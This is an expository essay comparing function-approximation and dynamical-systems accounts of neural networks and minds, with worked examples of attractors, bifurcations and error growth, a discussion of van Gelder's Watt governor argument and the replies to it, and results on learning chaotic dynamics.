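# Dynamical systems or function approximators: two ways to understand neural networks and brains

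## What do the two descriptions say about a network?

An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units and the adjustable connections between them, called weights. Researchers describe such networks, and brains, in two ways. One description treats the network as a function approximator, which is a system with adjustable parameters. Researchers judge it by how closely its mapping from inputs to outputs matches a target mapping, such as from photographs to the names of the things in them. The other description treats the network as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, but researchers disagree about which one explains what the network does. Critics of the function-approximator description argue that it leaves out things a good explanation needs.

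### Functions and how closely a network can match them

A function is just an assignment of exactly one output to each permitted input. Long multiplication and repeated addition are different procedures, but they compute the same function. One function approximates another to within a tolerance ε if their outputs differ by less than ε at every permitted input.

How far a network can go in this direction is the subject of the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a version for networks with one hidden layer, that is, one row of units between input and output. Such a network computes a sum

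G(x) = a₁σ(y₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(y_N·x + b_N),

in which each term is one hidden unit. The unit weights the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through σ, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Let every input number lie between 0 and 1. Then for every continuous target function, and for every tolerance ε above zero, some sum of this form stays within ε of the target at every point. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any closed and bounded region of inputs, and for S-shaped curves that may contain jumps.

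The theorem requires a continuous target, meaning that small changes of input make small changes of output. A yes-or-no classification jumps at its boundary, and for that case Cybenko proved a weaker result. The region of wrong answers can be made as small as one likes, and if the "yes" inputs form a single closed set, the errors can be confined to a thin margin just outside it. The guarantee also covers only inputs from a bounded region, and it requires enough units. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", while Hornik and colleagues left open how many would be needed.

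The theorem guarantees that a network with matching outputs exists, but it gives no method for finding the weights and does not describe how a network arrives at its outputs. In a smaller result, Hornik and colleagues showed that a network with n hidden units can exactly reproduce any list of n different inputs and their outputs, even if the outputs were assigned at random. Such a network may store only the list, using one hidden unit per entry. Another network may have learned a regularity that generates the same list. The two networks give identical outputs on those n inputs, although they may well give different outputs on input n + 1.

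### States and rules

*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) gives a general form of the dynamical description. The system starts in some initial state. At each time step, a transition rule f computes the new state from the old state and the current input, and an output function h computes the output from the new state.

A system's state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next, or the probabilities of what it does next if chance plays a part. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and velocity; the angle alone is not enough, because the pendulum passes through the same angle on the way up and on the way down. The sequence of states a system passes through is its trajectory. A system is autonomous if its rule does not change with time and it receives no outside input. Unless chance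 plays a part, an autonomous system's starting state determines its whole trajectory. In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the step-by-step rule. Schöner, Reimann and Lins (2014), in *The dynamics of neural activation variables*, use such equations to describe activity in the nervous system, on the grounds that brains have no clock that updates them in cycles.

### One unit, worked through

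The smallest network with a state is a single unit that feeds back to itself:

x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + u).

Here x is the state, u the input and w the strength of the feedback. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It leaves values near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones toward −1 or 1. The unit starts at rest (x = 0), receives an input of 1 for one step, and receives zero input from then on.

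| Step | w = 0.5, pulse +1 | w = 2, pulse +1 | w = 2, pulse −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

With w = 0.5 the effect of the pulse roughly halves at each step and fades to nothing. With w = 2 the state climbs to about 0.96 and stays there, long after the pulse has ended. A negative pulse sends it to −0.96 instead. So at step 10 the present input is zero in both right-hand columns, and the state is +0.96 in one and −0.96 in the other. No function of the present input alone can give both answers. Hornik and colleagues had listed the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target among the reasons why a network may fail, and a target that depends on the past produces exactly that. (One can repair the function by giving it the past inputs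 as well, and whether this disposes of the whole dispute is a question for later.)

The same unit can illustrate fixed points and attractors. A fixed point is a state that the transition rule leaves unchanged. With zero input, the unit's fixed points are the solutions of x = tanh(w x). The only solution is 0 when w = 0.5, but there are three when w = 2, namely 0, +0.96 and −0.96. Whether the unit returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance depends on the slope of the rule there, which is w(1 − x²). The disturbance shrinks at each step if the absolute slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) applies this criterion to the overall activity of a whole network. When w = 2, the slope at ±0.96 is about 0.17, so these two states are attractors, meaning that nearby trajectories converge to them. The slope at 0 is 2, so even a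 very small disturbance moves the unit away from that state.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. For w = 2, every positive start leads to +0.96 and every negative start to −0.96, so the border between the two basins is at zero. If the unit is at −0.96 and receives a pulse of +1, its state rises to −0.72, which is still negative, and then falls back. Two pulses in a row raise it to −0.42, and it falls back again. Three raise it to +0.16, across the border, and it then climbs to +0.96 without further input.

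A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of attractors when a parameter crosses a threshold. As w rises slowly from 0.5, the fixed point at zero stays stable until w = 1, where the slope at zero reaches 1. Beyond that, the fixed point is unstable and there is a new attractor on either side. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a network component around this threshold, with a feedback strength that the network can adjust between 0 and 2. In one test, a network had to report the first number of a random sequence after reading 600 more steps of noise. Networks built from the GRU or the LSTM, the two standard memory components of the time, ended with a squared error of about 0.99, no better than always answering zero. The new component got 0.16, and a variant in which other units of the same layer also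 adjust the feedback got 0.0005. These are averages over only three training runs, and the variant relies on more than bistability, but both versions had much lower error than the standard components.

The input can act as the parameter too. Suppose w stays at 2 and u, instead of arriving as a pulse, is sustained and rises slowly from well below zero. The unit stays low until u passes about 0.53, where the low attractor vanishes, and then it jumps to the high one. When u is lowered again, the unit stays high until u falls below about −0.53. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. Schöner and colleagues derive it for a similar self-exciting unit in continuous time and match it with an experiment by Hock and colleagues (1997) on apparent motion, the impression of movement that still images can produce. When contrast was rising, observers began to see motion at a higher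 contrast than the one at which they stopped seeing it when contrast was falling. With a simple threshold, both switches would happen at the same contrast.

An attractor can be a repeating cycle of states instead of a single point. With w = −2, the unit ends up alternating between +0.96 and −0.96 at every step. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* describes the same two-step oscillation in the overall activity of a network with strong negative feedback.

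The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate or converge. For the single unit, it is the average natural logarithm of the absolute slope along the trajectory. Near the attractor at zero (w = 0.5), this gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Near +0.96 (w = 2), it gives about −1.8, so small differences die out faster. A positive exponent in a system whose states stay within bounds usually indicates chaos, in which tiny differences grow until long-range prediction fails. Larger networks can be chaotic, but one tanh unit with constant input cannot, because its next state only rises or only falls as its current state increases.

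### Recurrent networks, transformers and three kinds of time

In a feedforward network, signals run from input to output without loops. A recurrent network feeds its state back to itself at each time step, like the unit above, but it has many units that also feed one another. Its simplest rule is h(t) = g(U x(t) + W h(t−1)), where h lists the activity of all units, x is now the input, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a squashing function such as tanh. Time here is the order in which the inputs arrive.

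The rule can limit which functions such a network is able to compute, however many units it has. Knorozova and Ronca studied networks of tanh units arranged in a line, in which each unit sees only itself, the input and the units before it, and all feedback weights are positive. No network of this kind can return the sum of an arbitrarily long list of integers. Adding zeros to a list does not change its sum, and for tasks with a neutral input like this, they proved that a three-state machine can replace each unit. A network of n units therefore has at most 3ⁿ distinguishable conditions, which is too few for a sum with no upper limit. This does not contradict the universal approximation theorem, which concerns feedforward networks with a fixed number of inputs, but it does show that those conditions should be stated when networks are called "universal".

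The transformer, the design behind most current language models, works differently. It receives a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector, using information from that vector and those of other tokens, and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. In a cycle called the token loop, a program then picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

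So three different things can play the part of time.

Layers can be treated as time steps, with the set of vectors as the state. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) write this step for residual networks, the broader family of networks whose layers each add an update to their input. The step is h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), where l is the layer and f may differ from layer to layer. Differential equations can be solved numerically in small steps of the same form. It is debatable, though, whether a short, fixed series of layers is a process in any interesting sense.

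A language model generating tokens can be described as a dynamical system. The state is the text so far, and the rule is the entire network together with the method of picking the next token. If the program picks tokens at random, the rule determines only the probability of each possible next state.

Training can be described as a dynamical system whose state is the network's weights, θ. The rule is gradient descent, θ → θ − η∇L(θ), which moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error L, with η setting the step size. Chemnitz and colleagues distinguish this dynamics *of* the network from the dynamics *on* the network, which takes place while the weights stay fixed.

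The same quantity can play different roles in different kinds of time. In the single unit, w is a constant while the unit runs and a state variable while it learns. Networks usually start training with very small weights and hence few fixed points, according to *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019), which analyses the same tanh unit. A single unit that starts this way must therefore cross the bifurcation at w = 1 during training if it is to hold a memory indefinitely. When applied to a language model, words such as "attractor" and "chaos" have no definite meaning until the kind of time is specified. An attractor in the token loop might be a phrase that repeats endlessly, while an attractor in training would be a setting of the weights.

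### Three alleged omissions, and two meanings of "dynamical"

Critics say that describing a system as a function approximator leaves out three things. The first is coupling, in which two systems continuously or repeatedly affect how each other changes. A mapping from given inputs to outputs, they say, omits the fact that the outputs help to produce the next inputs. The second is internal structure, because systems that are built differently can share the same mapping. The third is process-dependence, because what a system does can depend on the order, timing and course of its intermediate states, which may not be recoverable from the final output.

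None of these follows from the fact that a network is a dynamical system. In its weak sense, that claim means only that the network can be described by states and a transition rule, a condition that is very easy to meet. Chemnitz and colleagues hold that virtually any machine-learning algorithm can be described as a dynamical system. Knorozova and Ronca also count automata, the abstract step-by-step machines of computer science, as dynamical systems, so the weak claim does not even separate dynamics from computation.

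The strong claim is that the dynamical description explains better. Schöner and colleagues make this claim about the brain. Because the output of a recurrent network depends on its current activity as well as on the stimulus, they describe the neural dynamics instead of saying that neurons "encode" stimuli. This is an argument against mappings from the present stimulus, but much less clearly one against mappings from the whole history of stimulation, or against an analysis by circuits and features, in which researchers look for directions in a network's activity that represent something and for the connections that compute with them. To support the strong claim, a dynamical account has to predict something that these alternatives do not. The single unit suggests what such a prediction could look like. A complete table of pulse sequences and outcomes for w = 2 would show that three pulses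 flip the state and two do not, but not that the memory disappears once w drops to 1.

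## Why did some philosophers say that minds are dynamical systems and not computers?

From the 1950s onward, many researchers in cognitive science explained thinking as digital computation. On this view, a mind follows rules to manipulate symbols that stand for things. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the view its best-known form in 1976, when they proposed that natural minds are intelligent because they are physical symbol systems of the right kind. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an alternative in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, using a part of a steam engine as his main example.

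### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A factory's steam engine turns a flywheel, which drives the machines. The flywheel should turn at a constant speed, but it speeds up when the load falls and slows down when the boiler pressure drops. A governor corrects this by opening or closing the throttle valve, which lets steam into the engine.

An engineer could build a computer to do the job. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out the procedure that van Gelder imagined in an early version of his argument:

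1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure that is needed, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce it, and adjust the valve.
4. Return to step 1.

Each task has its own component, and another component runs the tasks in the right order. The components pass one another signals that represent speed or pressure.

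The governor that James Watt built in the late eighteenth century has no such components. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens. Van Gelder described the motion of the arms with this equation:

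d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and the left side is the angle's acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second term is the pull of gravity (g) on arms of length l. The third is friction at the hinges, which increases as the arms rise or fall faster. Without friction, the arms would go on swinging.

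If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° when it turns 60 times a minute. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 50 turns a minute to 60, the arms take time to climb from 44°, and with little friction they overshoot 60°. So the angle is not a function of the present speed. The state of the arms consists of their angle and its rate of change.

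The equation treats the engine's speed as given. But when the machine is running, the speed also changes, at a rate that depends on the valve and therefore on the angle of the arms. The engine and governor are coupled, which in Wheeler's terms means that a state variable for one is a parameter for the other.

Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor contains no representations and does not work in separate steps, that its timing is essential to how it works, and that its arms and the engine affect each other's behaviour at every moment. He then suggested that minds may be more like this governor than like a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

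### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

The angle of the arms rises and falls with the engine's speed, so one could object that it represents the speed. Van Gelder replied that the two correspond only when the engine is running steadily. When the load changes, which is when the governor matters most, they no longer correspond, but the governor still works. The angle also both affects the speed and is affected by it, so it is not a simple indicator. He concluded that "the notion of representation is just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply".

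William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, disagreed. In his view, something is a representation if it stands in for something else within a system that uses it. The position of the arms stands in for the wheel's speed in controlling the valve. The speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn it into a position that can.

Neither of van Gelder's reasons is a strong objection to this. A thermometer carried from a warm room into a cold one shows the wrong temperature for a minute, but it still represents temperature. A speedometer still represents speed even when the driver looks at it and brakes, which changes the speed it shows.

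Dynamicists, as supporters of van Gelder's approach are called, can answer that the equation already predicts the angle at every moment, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to the prediction. They are right, but calling it a representation does explain what the arms are for, and therefore what could replace them, such as an electrical speed sensor. Bechtel's argument about the governor seems stronger, but his standard for representation is easy to meet. By the same reasoning, the float in a toilet cistern represents the water level, so showing that minds contain representations in this sense is not much of a discovery.

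In 1995 van Gelder allowed that attractors or trajectories might serve as representations in the mind. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor does not represent anything, but objects that van Gelder cannot allow the mind representations and still deny that it computes. Van Gelder had described representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into communicating parts as a cluster, in which "a device with any one of them will standardly possess the others". If dynamical models of the mind contain representations, one should expect them to compute as well. And if an attractor can be a representation, it is hard to see why the angle of the governor's arms cannot. In 1998 van Gelder replied to Eliasmith and to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that he had never held that minds lack representations. A small group of dynamicists did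 try to explain the mind without them, but the governor gives little support to the idea that minds in general can do without representations.

### Steps, timing and mutual influence

Van Gelder is right that Watt's governor does not work in steps. But a system can change smoothly at one level and in steps at another. The voltages in a computer's circuits vary continuously, yet the computer executes one instruction after another. Likewise, the single tanh unit with w = 2 moves through a continuous range of values but settles at one of two, so it can store one bit. The governor example therefore doesn't show whether human reasoning proceeds in steps, which has to be determined by studying human reasoning.

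The claim about timing has held up better. An algorithm fixes the order of its operations but not how long they take. A computational governor only has to finish each cycle quickly enough, whereas the equation for Watt's governor specifies how fast its state changes at each moment. Van Gelder's psychological example was decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this model, a person's preference for each option rises and falls according to equations until one preference crosses a threshold. The same equations therefore predict both what the person chooses and how long the choice takes, whereas a theory that only ranks the options by value doesn't predict the time.

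A computational theory can also predict timing if one assigns a duration to each operation of the algorithm and adds these up, but the durations are extra assumptions. Eliasmith objects instead that in 1995 van Gelder presented a closely related model by the same psychologists as an account of high-level thought, although it describes the decision to eat in a setting with a single desirable object. Busemeyer and Townsend also describe their work as computational.

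Watt's governor and its engine are coupled, meaning that each influences the other, but so are the computational governor and its engine. The computational governor adjusts the valve, the engine's speed changes, and the governor measures the new speed on its next cycle, so the exchange is repeated instead of continuous. Coupling alone therefore cannot show that a system is not a computer, even when the system is an animal that acts on its surroundings and reacts to the result.

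### The dynamical hypothesis

In a 1998 paper, van Gelder turned the comparison into a general claim, the dynamical hypothesis, which has two parts. The "nature hypothesis" is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning that changes in a set of interacting quantities produce each kind of cognitive performance. Some of these quantities may lie outside the agent's body. The "knowledge hypothesis" is that researchers can and should understand cognition using dynamical concepts such as attractors and bifurcations. He restricted both parts to people and other animals and took no position on artificial minds.

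The nature hypothesis would be trivial in the weak sense of "dynamical", which also covers digital computers. Van Gelder therefore used a narrower definition, under which a system is dynamical if its behaviour depends systematically on the distances between its states. The tanh unit meets this condition, because the number of pulses needed to flip it depends on how far its state is from the border between its basins. But an A on the tape of a Turing machine is no closer to a B than to a Z, because all that matters is which symbol is there.

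Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn found a loophole in van Gelder's definition. If the distance between two states of a computer is defined as the smallest number of steps that lead from one to the other, computers count as dynamical systems again. Van Gelder conceded that he had to correct his definition to require a distance that can be measured without first knowing how the system behaves.

Randall Beer, who studies simulated agents and is sympathetic to the dynamical approach, had a more basic objection. He asked how anyone could tell whether a system is jumping around chaotically or following formal rules. He thought both frameworks are so broad that there is no fact about which kind of system an agent is, and that the question is which framework explains more. Van Gelder answered that there can be a difference even if nobody can detect it, just as a perfect forgery is still not a genuine banknote.

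This reply preserves the distinction but leaves it with little use, because the nature hypothesis applies only at the highest level relevant to explaining a given performance, and van Gelder left scientists to judge which level that is. Scientists can, however, check the prediction he drew from the hypothesis, that the best explanations of cognition will in the long run be dynamical. This is the strong claim about explanation again, and nobody can establish it by definition.

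### Is the governor a good model, and what counts as computation?

Eliasmith also questions what the governor contributes. Turing machines mathematically define a precise class of systems, so one can prove whether something belongs to that class. The governor is one particular machine, and there is no exact test for whether a brain is relevantly similar to it. It also isn't a building block for models the way an artificial neuron is. It serves only as an illustration, and neural network researchers had already made the points it illustrates, for example that very different systems can perform the same task.

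According to Eliasmith (2003), in *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Watt's governor is a standard example from classical control theory, the branch of engineering that described systems only by the relation between their inputs and outputs. From about 1960, engineers replaced it with modern control theory, which adds variables for a system's internal state. If this is right, dynamicists took their main example from a tradition that ignored internal states. The criticism applies more to the tradition than to van Gelder's equation, though, because the angle and its rate of change are state variables. Eliasmith proposes keeping representations and using modern control theory to describe how they change.

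His other main criticism is that Van Gelder used "computation" to mean the manipulation of symbols. Newell and Simon regarded symbol systems as only one kind of computer, and many neural-network researchers reject symbol manipulation but still regard the brain as a computer. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, for instance, define a computer as a physical device whose states cause transitions to other states, and Watt's governor would meet that definition.

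By 1998 van Gelder had largely accepted the point. He wrote that dynamical systems can compute without being digital computers, and that his hypothesis opposes only the claim that minds are digital computers. The general claim that minds do not compute therefore no longer holds, but the narrower claim that they are not digital symbol processors remains a hypothesis to test. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell argues that a full account of cognition needs both dynamical and computational concepts. She sees the important problem as explaining how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system.

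### Does a model that fits the behaviour explain it?

Mechanists raise a different objection. They hold that explaining something means showing how its parts and their organisation produce it. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model that fails this test may still describe the behaviour accurately.

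Watt's governor passes easily, since each term in its equation belongs to an identifiable part or force. A harder case is a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. People can wag their two index fingers in phase (in step) or in antiphase (in alternation). If they start in antiphase and speed up, they switch at some point to moving in phase. The model has a single state variable, the phase difference φ between the fingers:

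dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both patterns are fixed points. A small disturbance of the in-phase pattern always dies out, but a disturbance of the antiphase pattern changes at the rate a − 4b, so it dies out only if b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio of b to a gets smaller as the fingers move faster, and when it falls below a quarter, the antiphase pattern becomes unstable and the fingers switch to the in-phase pattern. But φ is a relation between two movements, and a and b do not correspond to any particular muscle or nerve cell, so in Kaplan and Craver's view the model describes the switch but does not explain why it happens.

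Van Gelder had already answered an objection of this type. He pointed out that Newton's account of the planets also consists of equations, and it is an exemplary scientific explanation. He argued that a dynamical account is good if it concisely captures what depends on what and makes testable predictions. The finger model makes such predictions. As the ratio approaches a quarter, the rate at which disturbances die out approaches zero, so a person who is about to switch should recover more and more slowly from a nudge to one finger. A curve fitted to the observed switching speeds would not predict this slowing.

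The answer counters the charge of mere curve-fitting, but it gives less support to the comparison with Newton. His variables are the positions of actual planets, so his account largely passes the mechanists' test. Successful prediction is also not always explanation, since we can predict a storm from a falling barometer without explaining the storm. The finger model explains why a switch should occur at a critical speed if the coordination between the fingers follows this equation. It does not explain why the nervous system produces coordination of that form, which would require evidence about brains.

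Bechtel thought that dynamical modeling and studying a system's parts complement each other. Researchers can take a system apart to find which quantities belong in the equations, then use the equations to describe how those quantities change together. On this view, dynamical models still explain the system's behavior, but they are no longer an alternative to studying its parts.

### From symbols to functions

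Van Gelder argued against the view that the mind is a digital computer, which he defined by four features: its variables take discrete values, its time runs in steps, its changes follow an algorithm, and its states have a systematic interpretation. A function approximator need not have any of these features. The networks in Cybenko's theorem contain no symbols, their values vary continuously, and the theorem does not specify a procedure. Van Gelder counted neural networks among the dynamical models. Refuting the symbolic view would therefore not settle whether a brain or a network should be explained as a function approximator.

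Given the starting angle of the arms on Watt's governor, how fast that angle is changing at that moment, and the engine's speed from then on, the governor's equation determines every later angle. The governor therefore implements a function from histories of engine speed to arm angles. Wheeler reports that van Gelder accepted this. Wheeler himself thinks that implementing a function is far too weak a notion of computation to explain cognition.

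To show that the mind is not a function approximator, and not just that it is not a symbol processor, a dynamicist would have to show that the function omits something an explanation needs. Van Gelder's 1998 paper contains the start of such an argument. He wrote that cognitive processes are always under way, and that their task is to keep changing appropriately, not to convert an input at one time into an output at a later time. This is an objection to a function that receives one stimulus and returns one response, but not to one that takes the entire history up to the present and returns the present output. Such a function has a value at every moment, and the process it describes never has to stop.

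## Is a dynamical system just a function with memory?

A function of the entire input history can reproduce everything that a system with a state does, and there is a more compact way to write it. The function takes the current state as well as the current input, and it returns the next state as well as the output:

f: I × S → O × S

I, S and O are the sets of possible inputs, states and outputs. For the single tanh unit, f takes the pair (u, x) and returns tanh(w x + u), which is both the output and the next state. Applying f repeatedly gives the whole trajectory. If the system is partly random, f can return probabilities instead.

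The history version and the state version are equivalent, since any function of past inputs can also be written as a system whose state is the list of all inputs so far. Such a state grows at every step and explains nothing, but it meets the definition. The function view can therefore describe any system with a state.

But f combines a transition rule and an output function, which is the general form of a dynamical system, so the same defence would also justify calling a function with memory "just" a dynamical system. It remains open whether a good approximation to one application of f also gives a good approximation to ten thousand successive applications.

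### Two exchanges on LessWrong

People on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have argued both sides. In a 2022 post there, *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, the neuroscientist Adam Shai criticised what he called the Standard View, that the brain computes by turning sensory input into behaviour. His main example was a person sitting still in a dark room. The person receives hardly any input and produces hardly any behaviour, but can still imagine an elephant dancing in a pink dress and then swap its trunk for a snake.

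One commenter called this a "straw view". The commenter argued that brains and computers both have internal states that change, so at their simplest they are functions from I × S to O × S, and that such a function can do arbitrarily complex things while its input stays constant. Another asked where the Standard View came from, since Shai had cited no neuroscientists who held it. Shai had already admitted in a footnote to some strawmanning. He replied that the Standard View allows for memory and internal states but does not help explain how people think.

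The commenter is right that the dark room example does not refute the function view. But if the input to f is constant, f reduces to a rule from S to S, which is an autonomous system. All the imagining happens in S, and the formula doesn't specify what the states are or how they change. Shai acknowledged that he had not worked out an alternative, so he found a gap but did not show that dynamical concepts fill it.

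Davis (2024), in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, took the other side. He replaced the term "deep neural network" with "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximator" to counter the impression that training a network is like raising an animal. One of his examples is a program that learned to play Atari games, which seems much less mysterious when described as function approximation. An older method used a table to store the expected future score of every action in every situation. That fails for a game like Pong, where positions and speeds vary continuously, so the program's designers replaced the table with a network that estimates its entries.

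A commenter objected that the phrase leaves out how the network computes the function. Looking several moves ahead helps in many games, so training might produce a network that itself carries out a search. Davis had allowed for something similar when he wrote that functions are so general that he couldn't rule out one of them implementing an agent. Another commenter complained that a description is meaningless if it applies to everything.

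These objections are fair, but they are reasons to study a network's internal structure by any method, including analyzing its circuits and features. An argument for dynamics in particular has to depend on what happens when the rule runs many times.

### Two rules that differ by less than 0.02

Take the tanh unit without input, x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t)), once with w = 0.98 and once with w = 1.02. From the same state, the two rules lead to next states that differ by at most 0.018. By the usual standard of function approximation, each rule approximates the other well. Here is what they do from a starting state of 0.5:

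| Step | w = 0.98 | w = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The two values of w lie on either side of the bifurcation at w = 1. With w = 0.98, the state decays to zero from every starting value. With w = 1.02, it settles near +0.24 from positive starting values and near −0.24 from negative ones, so the unit permanently stores the sign of its starting value. A small one-step error can therefore change the number of attractors, and so whether the unit has a lasting memory.

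Small errors stay small if the true rule brings states together quickly enough. Suppose each step of the rule shrinks the distance between any two states to at most k times what it was, where k is below 1, and the approximation is off by at most ε per step. Each step then multiplies the old error by at most k and adds at most ε, so the total never exceeds ε + kε + k²ε + … = ε/(1 − k). With ε = 0.018 and k = 0.5, this limit is 0.036. With k = 0.98 it is 0.9, which is nearly useless as a guarantee because the unit's state can't get much further than that from zero.

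A smaller error per step does not ensure a closer match in the long run. The rule with w = 0.5 differs from the one with w = 0.98 by up to 0.29 in a single step, yet both have one attractor, at zero. The rule with w = 1.02 differs much less from the w = 0.98 rule in a single step, but it has two attractors.

A defender of the function view can correctly reply that anyone who knows the exact function tanh(1.02x) can derive both of its attractors. But people who train networks on data have only an approximation, and they cannot tell from its error per step whether its attractors are right.

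### A guarantee with a time limit

Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, extended the universal approximation theorem to systems that change over time. Their theorem applies to a system of n variables that follows the differential equation x′ = F(x), where F has continuous derivatives. For any tolerance above zero, there is a recurrent network that can approximate every trajectory from time 0 to time T that starts in a given closed and bounded region. If the network starts in a suitable state for a trajectory, n of its units stay within the tolerance of that trajectory until T. To prove this, they approximate F with a feedforward network and then build a larger recurrent network around the approximation.

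The time limit is there because errors can build up. Suppose two rules differ by less than ε everywhere, and let L be a constant that limits how steeply F varies between states. Trajectories with the same start are then at most (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) apart at time t. If L is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, this bound guarantees that the trajectories stay within the tolerance up to T = 10 only if ε is below about 0.0000045, and up to T = 20 only if ε is below about 0.0000000002. The proof therefore fixes T before choosing the network, and a longer T may require a different and much larger network.

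However, attractors depend on how a system behaves over unlimited time, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network has the right ones. When the units with w = 0.98 and w = 1.02 start at the same value, whatever it is, they stay less than 0.1 apart for the first ten steps.

Most later theorems also cover only finite times, but Adrian Bishop (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, recurrent networks can follow the trajectories of randomly driven systems to any desired accuracy for an unlimited time. The limit ε/(1 − k) is a simple example of how an error can stay bounded forever, because the system keeps shrinking old errors. But in a chaotic system, a slightly wrong network will eventually lose the true trajectory, and at best it will get the long-run statistics right.

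### Accurate steps and wrong statistics

Weather and climate illustrate the difference. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next year, but the average and the usual range are predictable. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, tested whether networks with a low short-term error also reproduce such statistics. Their main example was the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of atmospheric convection from 1963. They trained networks on 10,000 points from the system to approximate how its state changes. One network had an average error below 5% on 8,000 new points. But when they ran it from a random starting state, its trajectory was unlike almost every trajectory of the Lorenz system.

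They then trained networks to match the derivatives of the rule as well as its values. The table of these derivatives, called the Jacobian, shows how a small change in each variable affects the next value of every variable. For the tanh unit, it is the slope. A network can have small errors in its values and arbitrarily large errors in its slopes. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) to tanh(0.5x) changes no value by more than 0.01, but it raises the slope at zero from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes the fixed point there unstable.

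Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three types of network:

| Network | Trained to match | Error in long-run distribution | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | values | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Plain feedforward | values and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.012 |
| Residual | values | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | values and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | values | 10.54 | 22.16 |
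| Fourier neural operator | values and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.051 |

The error in the distribution is roughly the average distance that points in the learned distribution would have to move to match the true one. The Lorenz system has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, with true values of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. A network trained only on values got the positive exponent about right but the negative one wrong, so it reproduced how fast nearby trajectories separate along the attractor but not how fast trajectories return to it. Matching derivatives helped in every case. The residual network got close to the right distribution without it, so the type of network also matters.

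The contrast was also large for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which became a system of 127 variables when space was divided into discrete points. The best network trained on values alone got 2 of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, while the best one trained on both values and derivatives got more than half of them.

A defender of the function view can adopt a stricter standard of approximation that covers derivatives as well as values, since the derivatives belong to the same one-step function. But the reason for choosing this standard comes from dynamics, and meeting it is not always enough. For one chaotic rule, the plucked tent map, networks matched both values and derivatives well and still got the statistics and exponents wrong.

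Park and colleagues explain this through shadowing. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a learned rule is close enough to the true one in values and derivatives, each of its trajectories stays near some trajectory of the true system. But that true trajectory may be atypical. For example, a system that starts exactly on an unstable fixed point stays there forever, but nobody would observe this from a random start. Their theorem therefore has to assume that the shadowing trajectories are typical, which they list as a limitation.

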